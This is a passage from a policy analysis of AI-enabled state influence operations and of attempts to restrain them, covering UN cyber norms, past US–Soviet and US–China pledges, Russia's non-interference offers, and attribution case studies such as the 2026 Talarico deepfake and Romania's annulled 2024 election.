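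Neither government clearly broke Principle 3. The American accounts were not mainly about elections. The people running the French accounts accused Russia of interfering in the Central African vote, and France could have presented those accusations as defence. But both campaigns fit paragraph 22's description of covert information campaigns, and both countries have joined consensus reports deploring such campaigns.

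Russia, China, Iran, Israel and the United Arab Emirates all have influence operations on record. All five are UN members, and none of them blocked the final report of the UN's cyber working group in July 2025. Israel signed its contract with Clock Tower X the following month. Within the next 15 months, OpenAI and Anthropic reported operations that they traced, with varying confidence, to Russia, China, Iran and the UAE.

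Clearer wording in the norms might not have helped. In December 2015, the month the General Assembly endorsed the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and a Russian expert had sat on the group that wrote the norm. But a campaign that officials dropped because of a norm would leave little trace, so lists of violations cannot show how often a norm worked.

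### Whether norms help when states break them

Supporters of voluntary norms argue that a norm gives other states agreed grounds for blame. Most do not claim that governments always obey the norms. In the 2025 report, states described the norms as expectations that allow the international community to "assess the activities of States". Without the norms, a government could object to a foreign operation only by saying that its interests had suffered.

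Governments use the norms to publicly assign blame for cyberattacks. In July 2026 the EU and Britain condemned Russia for using companies, activists and criminals as proxies for hacking, and the EU imposed sanctions on some of those proxies. The EU's delegate told the Global Mechanism that encouraging proxies was contrary to the UN norms, according to the UN transcript. Tonga, a small state, has also joined Australia and New Zealand in blaming a ransomware group's affiliate for an attack on Tonga's health ministry.

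But these cases concern hacking, for which an accuser can cite a norm. An accuser condemning fake accounts would have to rely on paragraph 22, which describes a threat but does not prohibit anything.

Accused states can also cite UN texts. In July 2026 Russia cited a 2018 General Assembly resolution under which states should substantiate their accusations, and said that its accusers had offered no evidence. Its delegate argued that either the evidence did not exist or the incidents had never happened. Iran went further, using the language of responsible behaviour to accuse Washington. Each exposure of a French or American campaign makes such replies more persuasive, so public blame does less damage to other states.

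The repeated game gives a rough idea of how costly blame has to be. In a deal between two governments, the cheat risks losing the other's restraint. A public pledge offers no such return, because China's hackers and propagandists do not stand down when France behaves well. Let B be everything a government loses through blame, including sanctions and damaged relations. It keeps its pledge only if its gain from cheating is no larger than B multiplied by the chance that others discover what it did:

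T − R ≤ qB

If a campaign's gain is 2 and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty from blame must be at least 10, five times the gain, to deter it. For a minor campaign with a gain of 0.2, a penalty of 1 is enough. Public norms should therefore work best against the small operations that cheap AI makes worthwhile. But small operations in minor countries also attract fewer investigators. If the chance of discovery there is only 5%, the penalty must be 4, or 20 times the gain. These figures are illustrative, like those for the two-party deal.

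The consequences on record look smaller than that for powerful governments. France faced no sanctions after Facebook removed the French accounts. The pressure on the United States came mainly from home, where the Pentagon ordered a review of its covert information operations after the Stanford and Graphika report. A closed government would face much less domestic pressure.

Cuba's delegate concluded that voluntary norms are only an intermediate step because they depend on each state's political will, and called for binding ones. Russia took the same position in July, according to NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association. However, the binding text Russia has in mind would include its broad view of what counts as harmful information. The American delegate had said earlier in the session that a binding agreement was impossible as long as some members were attacking others.

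The American argument against a treaty applies equally to voluntary norms, because a government that would break a treaty would break a norm as well. Cuba's argument for a treaty is also incomplete, because the rule of non-intervention is already binding and states have broken it for decades. A treaty could add a vote in parliament, domestic law that constrains officials, and negotiators who have to define their terms. The Council of Europe's convention had all these advantages, but it still contains an exemption wide enough for most influence operations.

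One advantage of voluntary norms is that states can agree on them without ratification. Brazil's delegate thought the 11 norms had stayed relevant for a decade because they address actions rather than particular technologies. Malawi's delegate said they offer predictability even where countries' laws differ. For covert influence, that predictability will remain limited until states agree on what the norms cover.

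Colombia suggested that each state could begin by publishing its own interpretation of specific norms, which needs no consensus. A government might declare, for example, that it regards covert campaigns around another country's election as a breach of norm (f). If investigators later caught it running one, it could still deny the facts, but it could hardly argue that the norm did not apply.

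## Deals between two rivals, from 1933 to Russia's recent offers

When two governments exchange promises, each can withdraw its own if the other cheats. The United States exchanged promises about covert conduct with the Soviet Union in 1933, received another promise from Moscow in 1987, and reached an agreement with China in 2015. Since 2017 Russia has offered the United States a new deal, which American officials have refused. None of the three earlier deals mentioned AI, but all concerned conduct that governments hide or deny, so they show which parts of the repeated game matter most in practice.

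### The Roosevelt–Litvinov letters of 1933

For sixteen years after the Bolshevik revolution, the United States refused to recognise the Soviet government. One of its complaints was the Communist International (Comintern), a Moscow organisation that directed communist parties abroad, including the American one. On 16 November 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, established diplomatic relations in an exchange of letters, *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933).

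Litvinov promised that Moscow would stay out of American internal affairs and refrain from any act, "overt or covert", that might harm the country's order or security. It would also bar from its territory any group that aimed to overthrow the American political system. The promise covered every organisation under the Soviet government's "direct or indirect control", including any that took its money, so Moscow could not escape it by paying a front group. Roosevelt promised the same in return, but only for the executive branch and within the limits of the Constitution and American law, so he accepted no duty to silence private citizens.

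The United States granted recognition immediately in exchange for a promise about future conduct. It could punish a breach by cutting off relations again, but that was a drastic response to a propaganda speech.

The State Department did not define what it would count as a breach until after the exchange. In a 1935 telegram to William Bullitt, the ambassador in Moscow, Secretary of State Cordell Hull repeated a list from the previous August. Under that list, Moscow would break its promise if a Comintern meeting on Soviet soil discussed the American Communist Party's activities, adopted proposals for the United States, or let the party's representatives take part.

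American communists spoke at the Comintern's congress in Moscow that July and August. One of them, Earl Browder, credited the party with leading a general strike in San Francisco, according to *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a survey in a German journal of international law. On 25 August the ambassador delivered a note warning of "the most serious consequences" if such acts continued. Bullitt (1935) reported that the deputy foreign minister, Nikolai Krestinsky, said before reading it that Moscow would reject any protest about the congress.

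The Soviet government replied in writing two days later that it had kept all its promises and had never accepted obligations "of any kind with regard to the Communist International". Hull answered in a press statement that the pledge plainly covered the Comintern, and that a government with absolute power over its territory could not claim to be unable to stop a congress in its own capital.

Hull had the better argument, since the Comintern was the obvious target of a ban on groups that sought to overthrow the American system. But the letters did not name it or appoint anyone to settle disputes. The Soviets had also used this defence before. According to the German survey, Britain obtained a similar pledge in March 1921 and protested six months later over speeches at a Comintern congress. Litvinov replied that the Comintern was no more part of the Soviet government for being based in Moscow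 than a rival socialist federation was part of the Belgian government for being based in Brussels. Twelve years later, Roosevelt accepted a promise from Litvinov that left the same loophole open.

Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan, which all had similar clauses, also protested in 1935. The Soviet Union rejected the complaints or answered with its own, accusing Japan, for example, of supporting anti-communist Russians in Manchuria. The State Department chose a press statement over a second formal note to avoid damaging relations further. A newspaper report of the time, *Russian Reds*, mentions a cut in American embassy staff but says officials had already planned it.

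The speeches were public, so the chance of discovery (q) in the repeated game was close to 100%. The promise still failed because Moscow expected few consequences for being caught. Better detection of AI-enabled campaigns would not help a deal if its parties were equally reluctant to act on what they found.

The pledge may have had a small effect. Bullitt noted that the congress's published resolutions set out a general programme for world revolution but contained no important reference to the United States. Moscow may have wanted to avoid offending the United States, or the Comintern may have had other priorities.

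Neither side later acted as though the letters bound it. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, when he wanted the goodwill of his wartime allies. In 1948 Moscow endorsed Henry Wallace, the Progressive Party's candidate for president (Saradzhyan 2020, *US-Russian Non-Interference Pact*). The United States broadcast to Soviet citizens through Radio Liberty, which the CIA secretly funded. Saradzhyan says the 1933 deal arguably brought some respite from interference, but the quarrel of 1935 shows that any respite was short.

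### The talks on disinformation, 1986–1990

By the 1980s the Soviet Union had a large apparatus for what it called active measures, which included forged documents, front groups and false news stories. Its best-known story was that an American military laboratory had created the AIDS virus. According to minulost.cz's *Active Measures in the Era of Glasnost*, which reproduces an American press release of April 1988, Soviet operatives usually placed an article in an obscure newspaper in a developing country, a Soviet periodical reprinted it, and Soviet news agencies sent it around the world. Moscow could then say that it was only repeating the foreign press. The Iranian operation of 2026 began the same way, by placing articles by invented journalists in small outlets.

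The United States first responded by exposing the stories. In 1981 it formed the Active Measures Working Group, with officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. According to a history published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a Pentagon research centre, the group blamed Moscow publicly only when its evidence was good enough to "get a grand jury indictment". This caution kept it from making a false accusation in 1983, when a fake recording of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher appeared. The group called the recording a forgery but did not accuse the Soviet Union, and the British punk band Crass later admitted making it.

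*The forgotten process* (Cull, 2021) describes how, in April 1987, the surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, told a visiting Soviet delegation that the United States would stop cooperating on AIDS research unless the campaign to spread the AIDS story ended. This threat was better designed than the one in 1935 because it was small enough to carry out, it concerned the same subject as the offence, and Washington could lift it if Moscow complied. Charles Wick, who ran the United States Information Agency (USIA), the government's public diplomacy arm, wanted to suspend all research cooperation, but Secretary of State George Shultz preferred diplomatic pressure.

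That October, Mikhail Gorbachev lost his temper over the working group's latest report during a meeting with Shultz. Atlas reported in the Chicago Tribune that Gorbachev pulled a marked-up copy from a stack of papers, and that Shultz had not yet seen the report. In November, Soviet scientists disavowed the AIDS story in official media. At the Washington summit in December, American officials showed Gorbachev evidence that disinformation was continuing. He then promised "No more lying, no more disinformation" and suggested regular talks on information.

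Delegations of officials and media executives met in Washington in February 1988, in Moscow that September, and in Washington again in February 1990. Mark Pomar, who attended the Moscow session for the American side, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) that Soviet officials at first vigorously denied spreading false stories. Then the head of the Communist Party's propaganda department admitted that Soviet scientists had long ago rejected the AIDS claim, and a foreign ministry official conceded that the ministry had sometimes issued "incorrect information".

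The Moscow session also produced a proposal for an early-warning channel, through which an embassy that spotted a false story could alert the other government and ask for a prompt correction. A government can correct a story without admitting that it planted it, so the channel avoids the hardest question in any deal on covert influence. A similar channel would have suited the false warning about La Paz's water supply, if Russia had been willing to use it. Cull reports that by February 1990 both sides had apparently kept a commitment to print corrections, and that the delegations considered disinformation a minor problem.

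Some of the changes were easy to observe. The Soviet Union had long jammed Western radio stations, and anyone with a receiver could tell when it stopped. In December 1988 Radio Liberty reported that all its broadcasts were getting through.

Disinformation was harder to track. American officials gathered examples from newspapers, their posts abroad and intelligence reports. In April 1988, four months after Gorbachev's promise, the United States Information Agency (USIA) reported that the KGB's forgeries and false stories were continuing unchanged. The agency's *Soviet Active Measures in the "Post-Cold War" Era* (1992) concluded that crude anti-American disinformation had fallen markedly between 1988 and 1991, though it never stopped. The USIA's job was to counter such stories, and it argued in the report that this work was still needed. Its finding of a decline is more persuasive than its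 warnings because the finding went against the agency's own interest.

According to the same report, Soviet operatives had changed their methods. They campaigned to make the KGB look benign, and tried to persuade Western governments that a Soviet collapse would leave aggressive new republics with nuclear weapons. The promise had covered lying and disinformation, and much of the effort moved to messages that were flattering, alarming or only partly false.

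It is unclear how much the talks themselves achieved. The Institute's history gives much of the credit to exposure, while Cull emphasises that the leaders listened to their negotiators and that the two countries dealt as rough equals. The USIA thought that Moscow had become conciliatory because it could no longer compete with the West militarily. If so, the promise was believable mainly because Gorbachev already wanted the benefits of good relations. In the repeated game, he highly valued continued cooperation (a large R − P).

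That value depended on who was in charge. When communist hardliners regained influence between autumn 1990 and spring 1991, crude anti-American disinformation partly returned. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the talks had produced an agreement that could bind Gorbachev's successors.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Like influence operations, this hacking was secret, and China denied it and left some of it to proxies. It also left a record that outsiders could count, unlike the conduct covered by the earlier deals.

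The United States had gradually increased the pressure on China over hacking. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, lists the steps. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze hackers' property. By September newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi's state visit, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

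Both countries made the promise, but it required little of the United States, which said it did not steal trade secrets for American companies. China's real gain was relief from the threat of sanctions and a smoother visit. The deal was simple because the United States did not have to give up anything it valued.

FireEye then examined 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests, and found 262 successful network break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) shows the monthly count falling from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the fall at 90% in two years and reports that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its pledge.

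The timing complicates that reading. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Its report considered the agreement one event among several and offered three explanations for the decline:

- **Reform.** Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and an anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state resources for private jobs.
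- **Exposure.** In 2013 FireEye's own subsidiary, Mandiant, had traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit, and other companies published similar findings.
- **Pressure.** The charges and the threat of sanctions made hacking more costly.

FireEye's count is also incomplete, because the company saw mainly its customers' networks and would have missed intruders who continued but became stealthier. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them. FCW's comparison with earlier years can also mislead. It compares the 13 groups that broke into American, European and Japanese companies after the agreement with the 60 to 70 that FireEye had tracked in 2013, but the 13 exclude other Chinese groups that were still active elsewhere in Asia and in Russia.

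The purpose of the remaining groups' hacking was open to dispute. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected data on navigation software from an American technology company. The software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye acknowledged that it often could not tell which kind of spying it was seeing without knowing what happened to the data. Such cases help explain why RUSI concluded that the pledge collapsed within months, while executives quoted by Reuters thought China was keeping it. The counts make it likely that hacking fell, but they do not show that the agreement caused the fall.

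The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, with stealing business secrets from companies around the world. The deputy attorney general said this broke China's promise. The prosecutors said the group's hacking ran from 2006 to 2018, which suggests that some of the theft had never stopped. The theft may also have moved from the army, whose officers were named in 2014, to a civilian service that was better at hiding it.

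By then Beijing also had less to lose. The Trump administration had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods that year, partly over intellectual property. A government has little reason to keep a promise it made to avoid penalties once it is already being penalized. The United States was using the same economic tools for several grievances against China, so it could no longer offer relief in exchange for this one kind of restraint.

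Violations of an agreement on influence operations would be harder to discover than theft of company designs. A company whose designs are stolen has network logs and can pay investigators to study them, while a voter who has argued with a fake persona has no logs and usually suspects nothing. In the calculation used for public pledges, offsetting a gain of 2 takes a penalty of 4 if the chance of discovery is 50%, but 10 if it is 20%. The threat that moved China in 2015 might therefore be too small to stop a covert influence campaign that China valued as much as the theft.

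### Russia's offers since 2017

In the summer of 2017, a few months after American intelligence agencies accused Russia of interfering in the 2016 election, Russian diplomats gave the State Department a written proposal that neither government meddle in the other's domestic politics. The Americans answered that it was not the time, according to *On the Russian Proposal for Mutual Noninterference in Domestic Politics* (Goldsmith, 2017), which draws on reporting by the journalist John Hudson. One official explained that the United States would have to "give up democracy promotion in Russia", which it was not willing to do. Democracy promotion includes funding independent media and civic groups and helping people get around censorship.

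Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, thought the refusal was too quick. A country under threat can strengthen its defences, deter the attacker or make a deal, and he argued that the United States had failed for years at the first two in cyberspace. Authoritarian governments saw American programmes for internet freedom much as Americans saw the Russian campaign of 2016, so the United States could offer to cut those programmes back. He had in mind an explicit understanding, like the informal rules of Cold War espionage, but was not confident the trade would be worth it.

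Goldsmith also named three hurdles. The two sides would have to verify compliance, agree on what interference meant, and both gain from restraint. He had worried most that Russia gained more from meddling than it would from being left alone. The written offer suggested otherwise, if it was sincere and not another attempt to cause trouble. But its sincerity is far from certain, because Moscow gave up nothing by making it.

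The State Department objected to what the United States would have to give up, and that objection would remain even if Russia could be trusted somewhat. Suppose American officials valued a year's relief from Russian covert operations at 3 and a year of democracy promotion at 2. The trade would be worthwhile only if they thought the chance that Russia would comply was above two-thirds. If they valued democracy promotion at 1, any chance above one-third would be enough. Being able to leave the deal after discovering a breach would lower the chance of compliance they needed. But Washington would have to hunt for fake accounts to discover a breach, while Moscow could see from the federal budget whether the American programmes had stopped.

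In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, one of the main funders of such work, and told diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness of foreign elections. Moscow thus got part of what it had wanted without a deal, and Washington has less to offer in a future one.

In May 2019 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly recalled the 1933 letters as a model for a deal. Saradzhyan, writing in April 2020, counted two Russian offers of a deal to the Trump administration, both refused. Charap and Timofeev (2019), in *Can Washington and Moscow Agree to Limit Political Interference?*, called the 1933 analogy unfortunate because both countries went on to meddle extensively in each other's affairs. Charap, an American at the RAND Corporation, and Timofeev, a Russian at the Russian International Affairs Council, still supported talks.

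They thought a treaty would probably be impossible to verify and that politicians would not risk their reputations on one. Instead, they proposed a politically binding code of conduct, which former officials and outside experts would draft with a few serving officials. Neither country would have to admit to past interference. The talks would cover all interference, not only hacking, because stealing paper copies of the Democratic Party's emails from a safe and giving them to WikiLeaks would have raised essentially the same problem.

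Saradzhyan, who directs the Harvard project Russia Matters, favoured a narrower pact limited to governments and the groups they fund. It would not restrict other media and civic organisations, because that would violate free speech. Saradzhyan also advised against a treaty because Congress would not ratify one. The table lists the main commitments in the two proposals and how the other side might learn of a breach.

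| Commitment | Proposed by | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing politically important information that state agencies obtained | Charap and Timofeev; Saradzhyan has a similar ban on leaking compromising material | The leak is public, but its source may not be |
| Not authorising state-funded bodies to buy political advertisements on social media or run online campaigns | Charap and Timofeev | Through payment records, the platforms or an insider |
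| Not judging the other country's election before international observers report | Charap and Timofeev | At once, because the statement is public |
| Not hacking the counting of votes | Saradzhyan | Through an investigation of the election computers |
| Helping to investigate complaints that are backed by evidence | Saradzhyan | The complaining government knows whether it got help |

The commitment on online campaigns would do most to limit AI-enabled influence operations, but it only bars a government from "authorising" a campaign, so the government could say that its contractor acted alone. The 1933 letters avoided this weakness because Litvinov promised to restrain organisations that took Soviet money, whether or not the government had ordered what they did. The commitment on election statements is the easiest to check, but only because it restricts public statements, which are mostly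 an American practice. Moscow would gain most from this commitment, while Washington would gain most from the ones that the two sides could not observe.

Critics reply that Russia's record makes the offer worthless. Saradzhyan lists likely reasons for the American refusals: Moscow's breach of the 1933 deal, its conduct in 2016, the difficulty of tracing online meddling, and the risk that a president would seem to abandon democracy and human rights. A trade also depends on a comparison that many Americans reject. As Charap and Timofeev acknowledge, they see no equivalence between openly funding a civic group and impersonating voters. Russia also denied having interfered at all. A government that promises to stop something it says it never did can keep doing it and repeat the denial, much as Moscow did in answering Hull in 1935.

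Saradzhyan points out that the United States, like Russia, voted against a 1993 UN General Assembly resolution that appealed to all states not to give overt or covert support to political parties abroad.

In September 2020 Vladimir Putin publicly proposed that Russia and the United States exchange guarantees of non-interference, including in elections. The next month American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over cyberattacks, including one on Ukraine's power grid and an operation against the 2017 French election, and a senior Justice Department official dismissed the proposal as propaganda. An offer that required a concession from Russia would have been harder to dismiss. Saradzhyan's clause on investigations could have served as a test, since the United States already had detailed evidence against named suspects and Russia would have had to decide whether to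 help.

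## Tracing a campaign to a government and penalising it

A promise to help with investigations is useful only once investigators have a suspect. Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which government, if any, was responsible. It usually takes five steps. Investigators notice a campaign, group the accounts and websites that belong to it, identify the people running it, and link those people to a government. Finally, someone with authority has to decide to make that link public.

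The repeated game used a single number, q, for the chance of discovery, but cheating usually has consequences only if several steps all succeed. Suppose investigators notice 60% of campaigns, group the accounts correctly in 80% of those, identify the operator in 70% of those, and identify the government in 60% of those. The victim's government then acts on half of the findings. These invented figures give a q of about 10%, just under the 11% that deterred cheating in the first example. If the victim always acted, q would be about 20%, even if investigators got no better at tracing campaigns.

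### Noticing a campaign

Social media platforms are usually best placed to notice a campaign, because they can see which accounts log in from the same device, register in batches or post in unison. Researchers and journalists see only what the accounts publish. AI companies see what their customers ask for, and intelligence agencies may intercept the operators' messages.

Platforms and researchers both miss a lot of foreign influence activity. A platform cannot see activity on a competitor's service, and researchers concentrate on large countries and widely spoken languages. If a security service uses AI to impersonate an exile's friend in a private chat, people outside the conversation may never see it.

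The fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, was easy to notice because its makers wanted as many people as possible to see it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened, an X account posted two clips in which a supposed former pupil falsely accused Talarico, once a schoolteacher, of sexual assault. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day.

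Fact-checkers exposed the fake within a day. A Lead Stories reporter phoned the real former pupil, who said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never behaved improperly (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detection tool rated the two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. None of this identified the makers, since a domestic opponent or a prankster could have used the same software to make the clips.

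### Grouping the accounts

Investigators group accounts by shared text, images, posting times, web servers and registration details, and by whether the accounts have spread the same group's material before. Platforms hold the strongest evidence, such as login records, so researchers must rely on public traces.

DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) shows how researchers link a new campaign to a known operation. Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian operation known for fake whistleblower videos and cloned news sites. In August 2026, X accounts that investigators had already connected to the group started or helped spread four falsehoods about the Baltic states. The campaign also copied the websites and logos of reputable media outlets, as the group had done before.

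Accounts can be wrongly grouped into one campaign, because genuine users pass on a campaign's material without knowing where it came from, and unrelated campaigns may rent fake accounts from the same supplier. The public sometimes groups accounts on very thin evidence. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, many people claimed online that Russian bots supporting the AfD in Germany, the MAGA movement and Reform UK had fallen silent. Graphika tested the claim in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable decline.

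Different kinds of account spread the Talarico video. According to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, the account that posted it had been set up in September with a real man's name and photo. Fifteen automated accounts shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The owner of that account may have had no connection with the campaign.

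Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tied the video to Storm-1516 on 21 October, a day after it appeared. *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), from the activist site YAC News, reports that Graphika had high confidence in this finding and that researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) gives part of the evidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The video also resembled one from October 2024, in which the group made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

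Talarico was already a target of other Russian operations. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes videos from mid-September that attacked Talarico and eight other Democrats. Graphika attributed the videos with high confidence to Operation Overload and to a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group, based on the videos' characteristics and how the accounts spread them.

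### From the operator to the government

Public posts seldom reveal who is running a campaign. Investigators need payment records, server rentals, intercepted messages, leaked files or an insider to find out. Banks, hosting companies, police and intelligence agencies hold most of this evidence, and much of it is in countries that will not cooperate. Operators also use stolen identities and middlemen to hide their involvement.

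Linking a campaign to a government depends on evidence that officials employed, paid or instructed the operator. The operator's name is not enough, because a Russian citizen in Moscow may be working for the state, for a businessman seeking the state's favour, or independently.

The researchers who examined the Talarico video could name Russia within a day only because others had spent years tracing such campaigns. On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. It said the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had helped pay for the centre's network of at least 100 websites, and that the centre had produced deepfakes (AI-made videos of real people). French investigators at Viginum published a detailed report on Storm-1516 in May 2025.

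Better evidence arrived eight days after the election. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) describes files that hackers took from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia whom investigators consider the operation's architect. The files confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's work. In 2022 and 2023, an associate regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites. According to earlier media reports, the associate belongs to the GRU's Unit 29155, which is responsible for sabotage and political influence operations.

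Payment records are much stronger evidence than a familiar style of video. But these records are from several years before the Texas video, and the evidence that the associate belongs to the GRU comes from press reports. The case against Russia is therefore strong for the operation as a whole and slightly weaker for this video. If a government started a new campaign with new people, investigators would lack that history and would probably need months or years to build an equally strong case.

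### Deciding to say so

Researchers can publish as soon as they are confident. A government also has to consider whether an accusation would reveal its sources, upset a negotiation or draw more attention to the fake. Its own electoral interests may matter too.

On the day Graphika published its finding, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, told reporters about a classified briefing. They described a Russian online campaign against Democratic candidates but could reveal little of what they had learned (Landay 2026, *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*). They also said that no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

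X suspended the account that had posted the video, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation almost 24 hours after the video appeared.

The executive branch said less. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections, did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the videos. On the eve of the election, Shalev (2026, *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*) found no statement in which CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence blamed Russia. Shalev's newsletter is hostile to the administration and may have missed a statement, but the Associated Press's account is consistent with its finding.

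Two years earlier, in October 2024, the same agencies had jointly blamed Russia for a video one day after it spread. The video appeared to show someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. In PBS's *U.S. cybersecurity officials warn of foreign efforts to sow doubt and chaos*, Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said the agencies had become more proactive after 2016 so that Americans would know what foreign adversaries were doing.

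Politicians can also use official accusations of foreign interference for political advantage. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reports that Democrats had prepared for the possibility that President Trump would allege foreign interference and refuse to accept the midterm results. Some of the September videos exploited suspicion of such accusations by claiming, under the stolen logos of news organisations, that Democrats were staging false-flag operations to blame Russia. Viewers who believed this would have been less likely to believe Graphika a month later.

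### The American offices that closed

Some of the government's silence may reflect a loss of staff. Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists what the administration had cut by July 2026:

- **Intelligence.** The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2022 to track foreign campaigns, lost much of its role when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) spread its duties among other offices. ODNI had already shed more than 500 people, about 30% of its workforce.
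- **Police.** The FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared its findings with state officials and social media companies.
- **Election security.** CISA lost about a third of its staff, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation.
- **Diplomacy.** The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda.

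Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs. The annual intelligence assessment of threats to the United States left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

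The free-speech argument for the cuts is reasonable in principle, because officials who warn platforms about foreign posts can end up flagging posts by Americans too. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, leaving the free-speech question open. But the argument applies to contacts with platforms about particular posts, and it is a weaker reason to cut the work of tracing foreign operators or telling the public about them.

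The government kept doing some of this work. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that two officials took over coordinating intelligence on election threats, and that a spokesperson described their briefings as on par with those in earlier election years. In September 2026, the Pentagon told its cyber and intelligence agencies to give elections priority, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The October briefing to Congress shows that the agencies were still collecting evidence about Russia.

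The loss therefore seems greatest at the last step. Warner asked how intelligence agencies would get a warning to local election officials now that CISA was so much smaller. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. Evidence that stays in a classified briefing affects whether a rival keeps a promise only if the rival expects Washington to act on it.

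### Romania's annulled election

Romania, by contrast, acted drastically in 2024 on much weaker evidence about who was responsible. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December the president published intelligence summaries describing about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

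The intelligence summaries compared the campaign to Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova but did not trace any account or payment to Moscow. Later that month the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party had paid for general messages about the election, which helped Georgescu. A domestic party had therefore paid for at least part of what had looked like a foreign campaign. The prosecutor general publicly blamed Russia in September 2025, nine months after the court's decision.

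| | Texas, 2026 | Romania, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What investigators noticed | A fake video of a candidate | Coordinated promotion of a candidate on TikTok |
| First public findings | One day after the video appeared | Ten days after the vote |
| Who published them | Researchers and fact-checkers | The president, using intelligence summaries |
| Evidence against Russia | Links to an operation that governments had already tied to the GRU | Similarity to Russian campaigns elsewhere |
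| Strongest response before the next vote | X suspended the accounts | The court annulled the first round |

The Romanian court ruled that undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology, including AI, had distorted the vote and given candidates unequal chances. It did not need to know which state was responsible, because a domestic culprit would have broken the same rules. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain attribution, since a country can protect an election without first resolving a dispute with Moscow over who was behind the interference.

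But the court's decision gave Romania a remedy without penalising Russia. Romanian voters bore the burden, and a foreign government that wanted them to distrust their institutions may have welcomed it. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence. Officials excluded Georgescu from the rerun that May, which the pro-European Nicușor Dan won.

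### How much confidence the evidence justifies

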